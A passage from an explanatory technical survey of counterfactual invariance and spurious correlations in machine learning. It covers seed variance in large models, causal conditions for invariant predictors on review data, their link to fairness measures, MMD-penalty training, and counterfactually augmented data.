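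Even if two models made identical predictions on ordinary text, they could still differ in their use of gender stereotypes, just as image classifiers could differ in their use of the background when cows always stood on grass. In "Mary is a nurse, and … works at night", a model could predict "she" from the name or from the profession. We need a sentence like "Mark is a nurse, and … works at night" to tell which it uses.

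A related problem concerns the models' internal workings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, analyse models that turn each input x into a vector f(x), give each possible output y a vector g(y), and compute

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

If two language models that predict the next token give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their internal vectors are varied enough, a single linear transformation converts one model's vectors into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this need not be true when the probabilities are only nearly the same, however small the KL divergence between them.

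Four labels are enough to illustrate the proof. Model A places the output vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" at north, east, south and west. Model B swaps "dog" and "car". In both models, f(x) has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct label's output vector. If the output vectors have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%, and lengthening the vectors brings the two models' predictions arbitrarily close. But "cat" is opposite "car" in model A and at right angles to it in model B. A linear transformation keeps opposite vectors opposite, so it can't turn model A's arrangement into model B's.

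The construction depends on very confident predictions, but ordinary text often has several plausible next words. Nielsen and colleagues did find dissimilar internal vectors in real image classifiers that performed similarly well. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were more alike, which fits the convergence of larger language models.

Two models can use the same features of the input even if their internal vectors differ. Models A and B, for example, could both recognise cats by their outline. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across five seeds, but models can store the same information in different neurons. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammar and topic from their models' internal activity, and these worked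 about equally well across seeds. To find out whether two models rely on the same feature, researchers still have to change that feature and compare the outputs.

### Retraining models with billions of weights

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models, which had up to 3.1 billion weights. It notes that such replication is uncommon at this scale, and cites comparisons of models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights that used one run per method. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, differing only in their starting weights, to study how much benchmark scores vary.

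*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares language models with 1.3 billion weights across eight seeds. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable, but accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. Some of that variation may be test-set noise.

Whether a finding holds across seeds also depends on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines the effect of training a model on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining. In models with 3 billion weights and three seeds per method, the effect kept the same direction in every category of practical task. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have made the method look either harmful or helpful. The grammar scores of models trained without synthetic data varied by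 1.6 points.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a speech recognition study, is the clearest recent parallel to the BERT experiments, although it varied only the fine-tuning seed. Six versions of a model with 2 billion weights had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out speech from the training source. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the held-out speech did worst. For three versions of a model with 8 billion weights, error rates spanned 0.06 points on the held-out speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The narrower range on Common Voice is not evidence that larger models vary less, because three runs usually cover a narrower range than six.

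The seed also affected how unequally the 2-billion-weight model treated speakers of different ethnicities. In a subset of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of that inequality, while how strongly the system compressed the audio accounted for 8%. Unlike the study's accent measure, this one was not mainly a by-product of overall accuracy, because adjusting for accuracy left 81% of the variance between seeds. Fine-tuning on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, weakened the seed's effect on most measures but did not remove it.

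### Consistency in current frontier models

Outside researchers can query the most capable current models but cannot retrain them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated tries.

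Random mistakes alone would cause some of that drop. A model that makes random mistakes 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. The questions are also harder for models than randomly selected easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one model had got wrong.

The exam measures consistency and does not identify the features behind an answer. A model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture and wrongly in another may have misread the image, made a random error or relied on a shortcut. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which narrows down the kind of task that causes trouble but does not identify the feature responsible. The results also cannot show how much a model's behaviour would change with another training seed, because repeated tries all use the same trained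 model.

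## What counterfactual invariance requires, shown on product reviews

A contrastive test needs a second version of each input, and researchers can't always make one. Replacing "he" with "she" is easy, but rewriting an angry product review as a pleased one without changing anything else is hard. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what researchers can learn about counterfactual invariance from data without these second versions. This depends on how the data arose, especially on whether the text causes the label or the reverse.

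### Potential outcomes and the parts of a review

Suppose a shop wants to predict from a review's text (X) whether customers will vote it helpful (Y), and an analyst decides that the reviewer's sentiment (Z) should not affect the prediction. Let Z be 1 for a pleased reviewer and 0 for a displeased one. Each review has two potential outcomes. X(1) is the text the reviewer would have written if pleased, and X(0) is the text the same person would have written about the same product if displeased. The reviewer writes only the one that matches their actual sentiment.

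Counterfactual invariance to sentiment then means f(X(0)) = f(X(1)) for every review. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" only approximates this comparison, because an unhappy reviewer might also have written less or complained about the delivery.

In another example from Veitch and colleagues, Y is the star rating a reviewer gives a film, X is the text of the review, and Z is the film's genre. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", who is known for romances, should not change the predicted rating. The two examples differ in causal direction. Customers vote after reading a product review, so the text causes the label and the data are causal-direction. A film reviewer's rating shapes the words of the review, so the label causes the text and the data are anti-causal.

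Nobody could list everything in a text that might matter, so Veitch and colleagues divide the text only by how its parts are causally linked to Z and Y. The letters and most of the examples here are chosen for simplicity.

| Part of the text | Helpfulness votes | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| W, which Z does not affect | clear writing | general praise, such as "superb" |
| V, which Z affects but which has no causal link to Y | cheerful adjectives that voters ignore | words that mark the genre, such as "zombie" |
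| B, which has causal links to both | extra detail that enthusiastic reviewers add and voters value | an actor who makes good comedies and bad films of other kinds |

In both examples, Z affects V and B. W and B affect Y in the votes example, but Y affects W and B in the film ratings example. Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on the text only through W, and that W exists whenever Z is discrete, as genre is.

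### How confounding and selection create an association

A model can rely on V even though V has no causal link to the label Y. This is because V carries information about Z, which may be associated with Y for reasons unrelated to the text.

One such reason is confounding, where a common cause U affects both. Suppose half the reviews are of books and half are of shoes. Of the book reviews, 80% are positive and 60% get a helpful vote. Of the shoe reviews, 40% are positive and 20% get a helpful vote. Within each product type, sentiment and votes are unrelated. But two thirds of all positive reviews are of books, compared with a quarter of negative ones, so 47% of positive reviews get a helpful vote and only 30% of negative ones do. A model could improve its validation accuracy by predicting "helpful" more often when a review contains cheerful adjectives.

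Selection creates an association by leaving cases out. For example, imagine 100 romantic comedies and 100 horror films, with half of each genre excellent and half poor, so that genre and quality are unrelated. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and every romantic comedy has that many but only the excellent horror films do, then all the remaining horror films are excellent but only half the romantic comedies are. A model trained on this sample would learn that "zombie" predicts a high rating, which would be wrong for horror films in general.

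### What an invariant predictor must satisfy

Because an invariant predictor uses only W, it inherits W's statistical relationship to Z, which ordinary data can reveal if someone has recorded Z. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives this relationship for three kinds of data:

| Data | An invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) independent of Z among cases with the same Y |
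| Causal-direction, with confounding but no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Causal-direction, with selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | f(X) independent of Z among cases with the same Y |

An association is purely spurious if, for anyone who already knows W and Z, the rest of the text adds no information about Y.

The proof follows the paths between W and Z in the causal graph. Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them. A path through a common cause or an intermediate step is open until we hold the middle variable fixed. A path through a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to, is closed until we hold the collider fixed. Selection holds a variable fixed, which is how it made genre and quality informative about each other.

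For the film ratings, every path from W to Z starts backward along the arrow from Y to W. The confounded path is W ← Y ← U → Z, and the selection path is W ← Y → S ← Z, where S records whether the film entered the sample. Comparing only reviews with the same rating holds Y fixed and closes all of these paths.

When helpfulness votes are confounded, the paths between W and Z are W → Y ← U → Z and W → Y ← B ← Z. Arrows meet at Y in both, so the paths are closed as long as we don't hold Y fixed. W is therefore independent of Z over the whole dataset. Comparing only reviews with the same vote would hold Y fixed and open the paths.

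With selected votes, the path W → Y → S ← Z is open because every review in the sample has passed the selection. Holding Y fixed closes this path but would also open one through a confounder or through B, so this case needs the extra assumptions.

### Why the two conditions usually conflict

A film rating predictor could output "good" whenever a review contains general praise. Suppose that in every genre, such praise appears in 80% of good reviews and 20% of bad ones, and that romantic comedies get more good reviews than horror films.

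| Genre | Rating | Reviews | Predicted good | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic comedy | good | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Romantic comedy | bad | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Horror | good | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Horror | bad | 70 | 14 | 20% |

Among reviews with the same rating, the prediction is independent of genre, as the theorem requires. Over the whole dataset, the prediction is correlated with genre, with the predictor labeling 62% of the romantic comedy reviews "good" but only 38% of the horror reviews.

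This gap follows from the law of total probability, which *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) uses to prove the conflict for labels with two values. Let t be the share of good reviews that the model predicts to be good, u the share of bad reviews that it predicts to be good, and b the share of a genre's reviews that are good. If t and u are the same for both genres, the share of a genre's reviews that the model labels "good" is

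tb + u(1 − b) = u + (t − u)b.

The difference between the genres is therefore (t − u) times the difference in b, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It disappears only if the genres have equal shares of good reviews or if t = u, in which case the prediction is unrelated to the rating. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes the second exception as a useless predictor. (With three or more possible labels, both conditions can also hold in special cases where the differences cancel.)

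The pattern reverses for helpfulness votes. Suppose half of 100 positive reviews and half of 100 negative reviews are clearly written. Among the positive reviews, 40 clear ones and 20 unclear ones get helpful votes. Among the negative reviews, 30 clear ones and 10 unclear ones do. A predictor that labels only the clear reviews "helpful" does so for half of each group, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. But among the reviews that got helpful votes, it labels 67% of the positive ones "helpful" (40 of 60) and 75% of the negative ones (30 of 40). Book buyers write more positive reviews and vote more generously, so a helpful vote for a positive review is weaker evidence of clear writing.

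An analyst who applied the wrong condition would reject both of these invariant predictors. To be independent of genre overall, the film predictor would have to either use something that genre affects, which breaks invariance, or lose its information about the rating. Developers therefore need to know the causal structure before they train a model to satisfy one of the conditions.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) points out that the direction of causation in language data is often debatable, since a writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have chosen the label after reading the text. The direction is clearer in the MNLI sentence pairs, because crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to match it.

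Veitch and colleagues also assume that W and Z have no common cause of their own. If book reviewers wrote more clearly than shoe reviewers, clear writing would be associated with positive sentiment even though sentiment didn't affect it. A predictor based on clear writing would still be invariant but would fail the independence condition, so enforcing the condition would discard useful information.

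### Passing the condition without being invariant

If the causal graph is correct, a predictor that violates the right condition is not invariant, but one that satisfies it may still be as far from invariant as possible. For example, let Z be 0 or 1, and let X be the exclusive-or of Z and a fair coin toss that also gives 0 or 1, so that X is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The predictor is f(X) = X.

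| Z | Coin | Prediction | Prediction if Z had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1, so it is independent of Z. But changing Z while the coin stays the same reverses every prediction. Independence requires only that predictions have the same distribution in both groups, while invariance requires each case's prediction to stay the same when Z changes. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that the independence condition can also be misleading if some values of Z never occur in the data or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and X.

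Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same construction in a proof and then calculate how large the gap can be. Their argument applies to a classifier that labels half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones "helpful", with no confounding between sentiment and the rest of the text. Each review is one of four types: the prediction would be "helpful" whatever the sentiment, "unhelpful" whatever the sentiment, "helpful" only if the review were positive, or "helpful" only if it were negative. If the first type has a share λ of the reviews, then to match the observed halves, the second must also have a share λ, and the third and fourth must have 0.5 − λ each. Changing the sentiment would change the prediction only for the last two types, which together make up 1 − 2λ of the reviews. Since λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the data are consistent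 with a classifier that never changes its prediction, one that always does, and anything in between.

Independence alone therefore doesn't limit how often predictions change, but we can calculate a limit if we also know how common each prediction is. By the same reasoning, if the classifier labels a share p of each group "helpful", the share of predictions that change is at most twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. For example, if it labels 5% of each group "helpful", at most 10% of predictions can change.

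Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from this set would almost never be invariant. This is a good reason not to infer exact invariance from independence. It is weaker evidence about how a particular trained classifier behaves, because training does not draw models at random and a classifier could be very close to invariant without being exactly so.

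Fawkes and Evans found that, for almost all discrete causal models, invariant functions can use only variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. So if Z affects every variable, an invariant function must give every input the same prediction.

Their example of an exception shows why exceptions are rare. Let X be a random 0 or 1, plus 2 if Z is 1. Z affects X but never changes whether X is odd or even, so a predictor could use only whether X is odd or even and be invariant. Now suppose that Z adds 1 instead of 2 in one case in 100. Changing Z then changes whether X is odd or even in 1% of cases, so the predictor is no longer exactly invariant. But a predictor that changes 1% of the time may be good enough in practice, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful approximate invariance for text, even though sentiment can affect almost every word. It does mean that developers should expect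 to reduce a model's dependence on Z rather than eliminate it.

### The link to fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same requirement as counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced. Fairness research calls the two independence conditions demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity means f(X) is independent of Z, so each group gets the favourable prediction equally often. Equalised odds means f(X) is independent of Z among people with the same outcome, so each group has the same true and false positive rates. Veitch and colleagues conclude that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

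*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third measure, calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. In its recidivism example, the matching measure is demographic parity if race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it.

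They tested this on a dataset about adults' incomes, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and three kinds of bias. For each kind, they built a counterfactually fair predictor and measured the difference between the groups:

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded label | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection that depends on the label | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
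| Selection that depends on the input | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the predictor nearly satisfies the measure that matches the source of bias and violates the other two. An auditor who chose the wrong measure would have called a counterfactually fair predictor unfair. The experiment doesn't show that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it satisfies the matching measure.

Anthis and Veitch prove the reverse, but only by assuming that no causal effects cancel exactly, which excludes cases like the exclusive-or. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows why such assumptions matter. Suppose a lender scores applicants by how many standard deviations their income is above their own group's average. If incomes follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. But a person's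 score in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between the incomes people would have in one group and in the other. Someone who scores 1 would also score 1 in the other group if ρ is 1, but would score 0 on average if ρ is 0. No experiment can measure ρ, because we can't observe both incomes for the same person.

The lender's score uses group membership to cancel the effect of group membership on income. Training a model to satisfy demographic parity rewards this kind of cancellation, so the assumption that effects do not cancel is least reliable when a developer has enforced parity.

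The counterfactual may also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, and list several versions of the world in which he is white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Each version gives him a different X(z), and a predictor could be invariant to one change but not another.

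### Uninformative features, invariant labels and the word "spurious"

In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed another way to define what a model should ignore, besides counterfactual invariance. They considered any association between a single word and the label spurious in language tasks, because context can always change what a word contributes. On this view, no word in a good dataset is informative about the label on its own. Eisenstein compares this definition with label invariance, which means that changing the feature would not change the correct answer.

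Eisenstein uses short reviews with three parts, such as "the pizza / was / delicious". Suppose 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but the label is invariant to the food, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change whether a review is positive. Eisenstein considers such features the most dangerous, because another set of reviewers could easily prefer sushi.

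A feature can also affect the label without being informative on its own. Suppose four endings are equally common: "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word alone predicts sentiment. But changing either one reverses the sentiment. This is the exclusive-or again, now in the label instead of the prediction. Such balance is rare in real text. Almost every word is somewhat informative, so Eisenstein argues that identifying the harmful associations requires knowledge of the task.

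Negation is a difficult case in sentence inference because it predicts "contradiction" too strongly in MNLI, yet adding "not" to a sentence often does change the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this kind are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones. Full invariance to them would make a model worse. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, in which a minimal edit changes the right answer and the prediction should change with it. A model that always predicts the same label fails every sensitivity test, even though it passes every invariance test.

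One could object that "spurious" is then only the analyst's opinion. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed research papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to an association because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold in new data, was not what a person would use, or could cause harm. These reasons can conflict. For example, tides and the brightness of the night are associated only because the moon affects both. The association is therefore spurious in the statistical sense, but it is reliable enough to be useful for prediction.

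Veitch and colleagues accept much of this, since they leave the choice of Z to the analyst. Their theorem holds for any choice but does not justify one over another. Two auditors who choose different Zs could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

### Testing with generated counterfactuals

Researchers can now use generative models to approximate X(z) instead of relying on independence conditions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used one language model to remove a suspect feature from sentence pairs and another to check that the right answer had not changed. It examined ten features, each associated with a label in MNLI. Removing the feature lowered the predicted probability of that label for nine of the ten in BERT but only six in RoBERTa, with the same result for all three seeds. One combination, "always" or "every" in the premise with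 "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, was strongly associated with contradiction, but neither model measurably relied on it. An association in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a particular model uses it.

In a check of 100 edits, 94 left the right answer unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit can't keep everything else fixed. When several suspect features occurred together, the language model removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each.

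*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chest X-rays, using classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A generator produces 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. It is designed to preserve the patient's other characteristics. The framework then measures a classifier's average loss on these images and its flip rate, which is how often its decision changes from the one it made on the original X-ray. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require a diagnosis, so a hospital could do it for unlabeled X-rays.

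To test the framework, Ibrahim and colleagues made a classifier increasingly biased by adding a fixed amount to the log-odds it gave for female patients.

| Amount added | Loss on original images | Average loss on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |

The ordinary loss barely changed until the bias was large, while the loss on generated images rose at every step. The researchers also trained classifiers on data in which sex or age was associated with the disease. They increased the bias over nine steps and repeated the experiment three times. On average, the loss on generated images rose at 8.66 of the nine steps, and the ordinary loss rose at 6.33.

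The absolute values are harder to interpret. Even with no added bias, the loss was much higher on generated images than on real ones. On X-rays from a different collection, the ordinary classifier had a flip rate of 14.3%, and the one with the strongest age bias had 17.4%. The ordinary classifier may depend on age and sex, or the generator may have altered signs of disease along with them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend checking the generator separately and testing on outside data. Comparisons between classifiers on the same generated images are more reliable than a single flip rate because the images have the same flaws for every classifier, although some classifiers may be more sensitive to those flaws than others.

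## Training a review classifier to ignore an irrelevant feature

The independence conditions for review data can also be used in training. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and this penalty grows as the model's predictions depart from the condition that fits the data's causal structure. The method requires a record of Z, the feature that should not matter, for each training example, but it does not require rewritten reviews.

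### A penalty on the gap between two groups

The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that can be estimated from samples. Let a and a′ be a model's predictions for two random positive reviews, and b and b′ its predictions for two random negative ones. A function k scores how similar two predictions are, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0. Then

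MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

If the distribution of predictions does not depend on sentiment, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. Veitch and colleagues use a Gaussian k, for which the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The MMD therefore also detects a difference in spread between groups with the same average prediction.

For yes-or-no predictions, the formula reduces to 2(1 − c)(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of "yes" in the two groups and c is the similarity between a "yes" and a "no". The MMD is therefore proportional to the gap between the shares.

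With two values each for Z and the label Y, the two penalties are

marginal = MMD(f(X) when Z = 0, f(X) when Z = 1)

conditional = MMD(f(X) when Z = 0 and Y = 0, f(X) when Z = 1 and Y = 0) + MMD(f(X) when Z = 0 and Y = 1, f(X) when Z = 1 and Y = 1).

The film predictor that relied on general praise has a conditional penalty of 0. The marginal penalty would still count the 24-point gap between the genres against it, even though it is already invariant to genre.

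Training goes as follows:

1. Choose Z and record it, or a stand-in for it, for every training example. Veitch and colleagues use a review's star rating as a stand-in for sentiment.
2. Work out how the data arose. Use the marginal penalty for causal-direction data with confounding, and the conditional penalty for anti-causal data or selection.
3. Draw a batch of examples, sort the model's predictions into groups by Z (and by Y for the conditional penalty), and estimate the penalty from them.
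4. Adjust the weights to reduce cross-entropy + λ × penalty, and repeat with new batches until the validation loss stops improving.
5. Train again with other values of λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

The batches have to be large because the conditional penalty splits each one into four groups. Veitch and colleagues used 1,024 reviews per batch, which left about 150 in each of the smallest groups. The trained model needs only the text, since Z is used only to compute the penalty.

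Fawkes and Evans showed that a model can satisfy the independence condition without being invariant, so contrastive tests are needed to check whether the penalty works on a real model.

### A planted signal and swapped adjectives

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery to predict whether each review gave a high star rating. In their first experiment, they planted an irrelevant feature, Z, in the text. They set Z for each review by coin toss and added a matching suffix to common words, so "the" became "thexxxxx" if Z was 1 and "theyyyyy" if it was 0. They then selected reviews so that Z matched the label only 30% of the time. The label was therefore usually the opposite of Z, which made the suffix useful for predicting it. Since they knew exactly how Z had changed the text, they could produce a perfect counterfactual by swapping the suffixes.

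The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so these data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the right one. This penalty had little effect on ordinary test accuracy, and with it, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy. On 3,699 test reviews, this difference is too large to be test-set noise. However, all the models used the same seed, so some of the difference could come from the seed.

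The second experiment used real sentiment as Z and two different labels. For causal-direction data, the label was whether readers had voted a review helpful. For anti-causal data, it was whether the shop had tagged the product as "Clothing", a tag that items such as boots usually lack. Veitch and colleagues again arranged for Z and the label to match 30% of the time. To test the models, they replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa, a much rougher counterfactual than swapping suffixes.

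In both datasets, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive, although its predicted probabilities changed by only about three to four percentage points on average.

A calculation suggests why the marginal penalty, which is the wrong one here, can make the model depend on sentiment. Only 30% of the positive reviews are of products tagged "Clothing", compared with 70% of the negative ones. An invariant model that recognises 90% of the tagged products and wrongly tags 10% of the others would answer "Clothing" for 34% of positive reviews and 66% of negative ones. The marginal penalty shrinks as this gap closes, and the model can close it by answering "Clothing" more often when the adjectives are cheerful.

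### Reviews with a different mix, and negation in MNLI

Veitch and colleagues also tested the models on data in which sentiment matched the label more or less often than in training. A rule that called every negative review helpful and every positive one unhelpful would be right 70% of the time on the training data, but only 20% of the time if the match rate rose from 30% to 80%. The unpenalised helpfulness model relied on sentiment enough to do worse than chance in that test. The unpenalised clothing model also lost accuracy, but much less, probably because product type is easier to predict from a review's text than readers' votes are.

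Models with the matching penalty performed better in both cases, but they were somewhat less accurate on the original mix, where sentiment was a useful clue.

Another experiment used a naturally occurring association between negation and contradiction in MNLI. Veitch and colleagues took the presence of a word like "not" in the second sentence as Z and measured accuracy separately for each combination of Z and label. Because these data are anti-causal, the conditional penalty was expected to help. It greatly improved accuracy in the worst group but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve accuracy in the worst group.

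When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label. Its predictions were then perfectly invariant but useless, and its accuracy in the worst group fell to zero. The MNLI result is also weaker evidence about invariance than the suffix experiment, because accuracy by group does not show whether removing the negation would change a prediction, as it often should.

### When the best invariant predictor carries over

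Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues explains when a model with good shifted performance can come from the training data alone. It covers new data with the same causal graph and the same overall share of each label, in which only the confounder or the selection rule has changed. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution is then also the best invariant predictor on the new one, if one of these conditions holds:

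- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal-direction with selection but no confounding, and the association between Z and the label is purely spurious.
- The data are causal-direction with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder adds to the label without changing the effect of the text.

An invariant predictor can use only W, the part of the text that Z does not affect, so the best one predicts the average label for each value of W. The proof shows that this average stays the same. Suppose general praise appears in 80% of good film reviews and 20% of bad ones, and half of all reviews are good. A review with praise is then good with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, whatever the mix of genres. If 80% of reviews were good, the probability would be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so the theorem requires the share of each label to stay fixed.

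The last condition rules out cases where, for example, book buyers reward clear writing and shoe buyers ignore it. In such a case, a different mix of books and shoes would change how well clear writing predicts votes, and the old data would not be enough to determine the new relationship.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, so a predictor that uses Z could still do better on the new data. Theorem 4.4 concerns the predictor with the best worst-case result over all the permitted shifts. In general, this is not the best invariant predictor, but the two are the same under the conditions of Theorem 4.2 if the association is purely spurious and no value of Z determines the label.

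Suppose reviewers write "hilarious" if a film is both good and a comedy, and the text contains no other clue. Changing a good comedy's genre would remove the word, so a predictor that is invariant to genre cannot use it and must label every review the same. If half the films are good, its accuracy is 50%. Labeling a review good only if it contains "hilarious" gives the correct label for all the bad films and all the good comedies. Its accuracy is 75% if half the good films are comedies, and at least 50% for any mix of genres. Invariance therefore discards information that improves accuracy whenever some good films are comedies. A developer who wants invariance for fairness might accept the lower accuracy, but one who only wants accuracy on new data should not.

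### What the lost accuracy indicates

The unpenalised models in these experiments relied on Z because it helped them predict the label, so the results are evidence of structural failure as much as of underspecification.

A spurious clue can lower cross-entropy without improving accuracy, as the ground can in the cow photographs. Here the clue also improved accuracy, probably because the text of some reviews is unclear and the clue can then determine the classifier's answer.

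By contrast, removing the timestamps from the kidney-injury model had no visible cost, and the next method includes another such case.

### Asking people to rewrite the reviews

Developers can pay people to write counterfactuals instead of penalising a gap between groups. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without unnecessary changes. A worker might change "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes". Words like "horror" and "romantic" stay in both versions of a review, and the two versions have opposite labels, so these words no longer predict the label. These pairs differ in sentiment and keep the rest of the review the same, whereas the pairs in the definition of counterfactual invariance differ only in the irrelevant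 feature, Z.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on 488 ordinary reviews and on their rewritten versions.

| Training reviews | Ordinary reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 ordinary | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 ordinary and 1,700 rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 ordinary | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 ordinary and 1,700 rewritten | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Adding rewritten reviews to the large training set raised accuracy on rewritten reviews by 5.6 points, with no measured loss of accuracy on the original reviews. Because the test set had only 488 reviews, a loss of a point or so could have gone unnoticed, and the 1.7-point loss with the smaller training set could be due to chance.

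Some of the gain may come from learning how crowd workers rewrite reviews, since another BERT model could tell rewritten reviews from ordinary ones 77% of the time. Tests on text from other sources avoid this problem. Training BERT on 3,400 reviews that included rewritten ones, rather than on 3,400 ordinary reviews, raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

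The method did not work as well for sentence inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and edited versions of them. It did no better on MNLI than models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and it did worse when the researchers added "and false is not true" to every second sentence, which leaves the right answer unchanged. They suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, perhaps because adding a "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction.

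Small edits also repeat most of the original wording. The edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset. If an edit takes as long to write as a new example, writing the new example may be a better use of that time.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) tried to restore that variety by having a language model write looser counterfactuals. These improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings worked better than human edits. This supports the explanation about variety, but does not show whether looser edits would help with sentence inference.

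### Pairs that should receive the same prediction

Noisy counterfactual matching uses pairs that differ only in what should not matter, such as one patient's X-rays from two machines. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, require a linear classifier with weights θ to satisfy

θ·(x − x′) = 0

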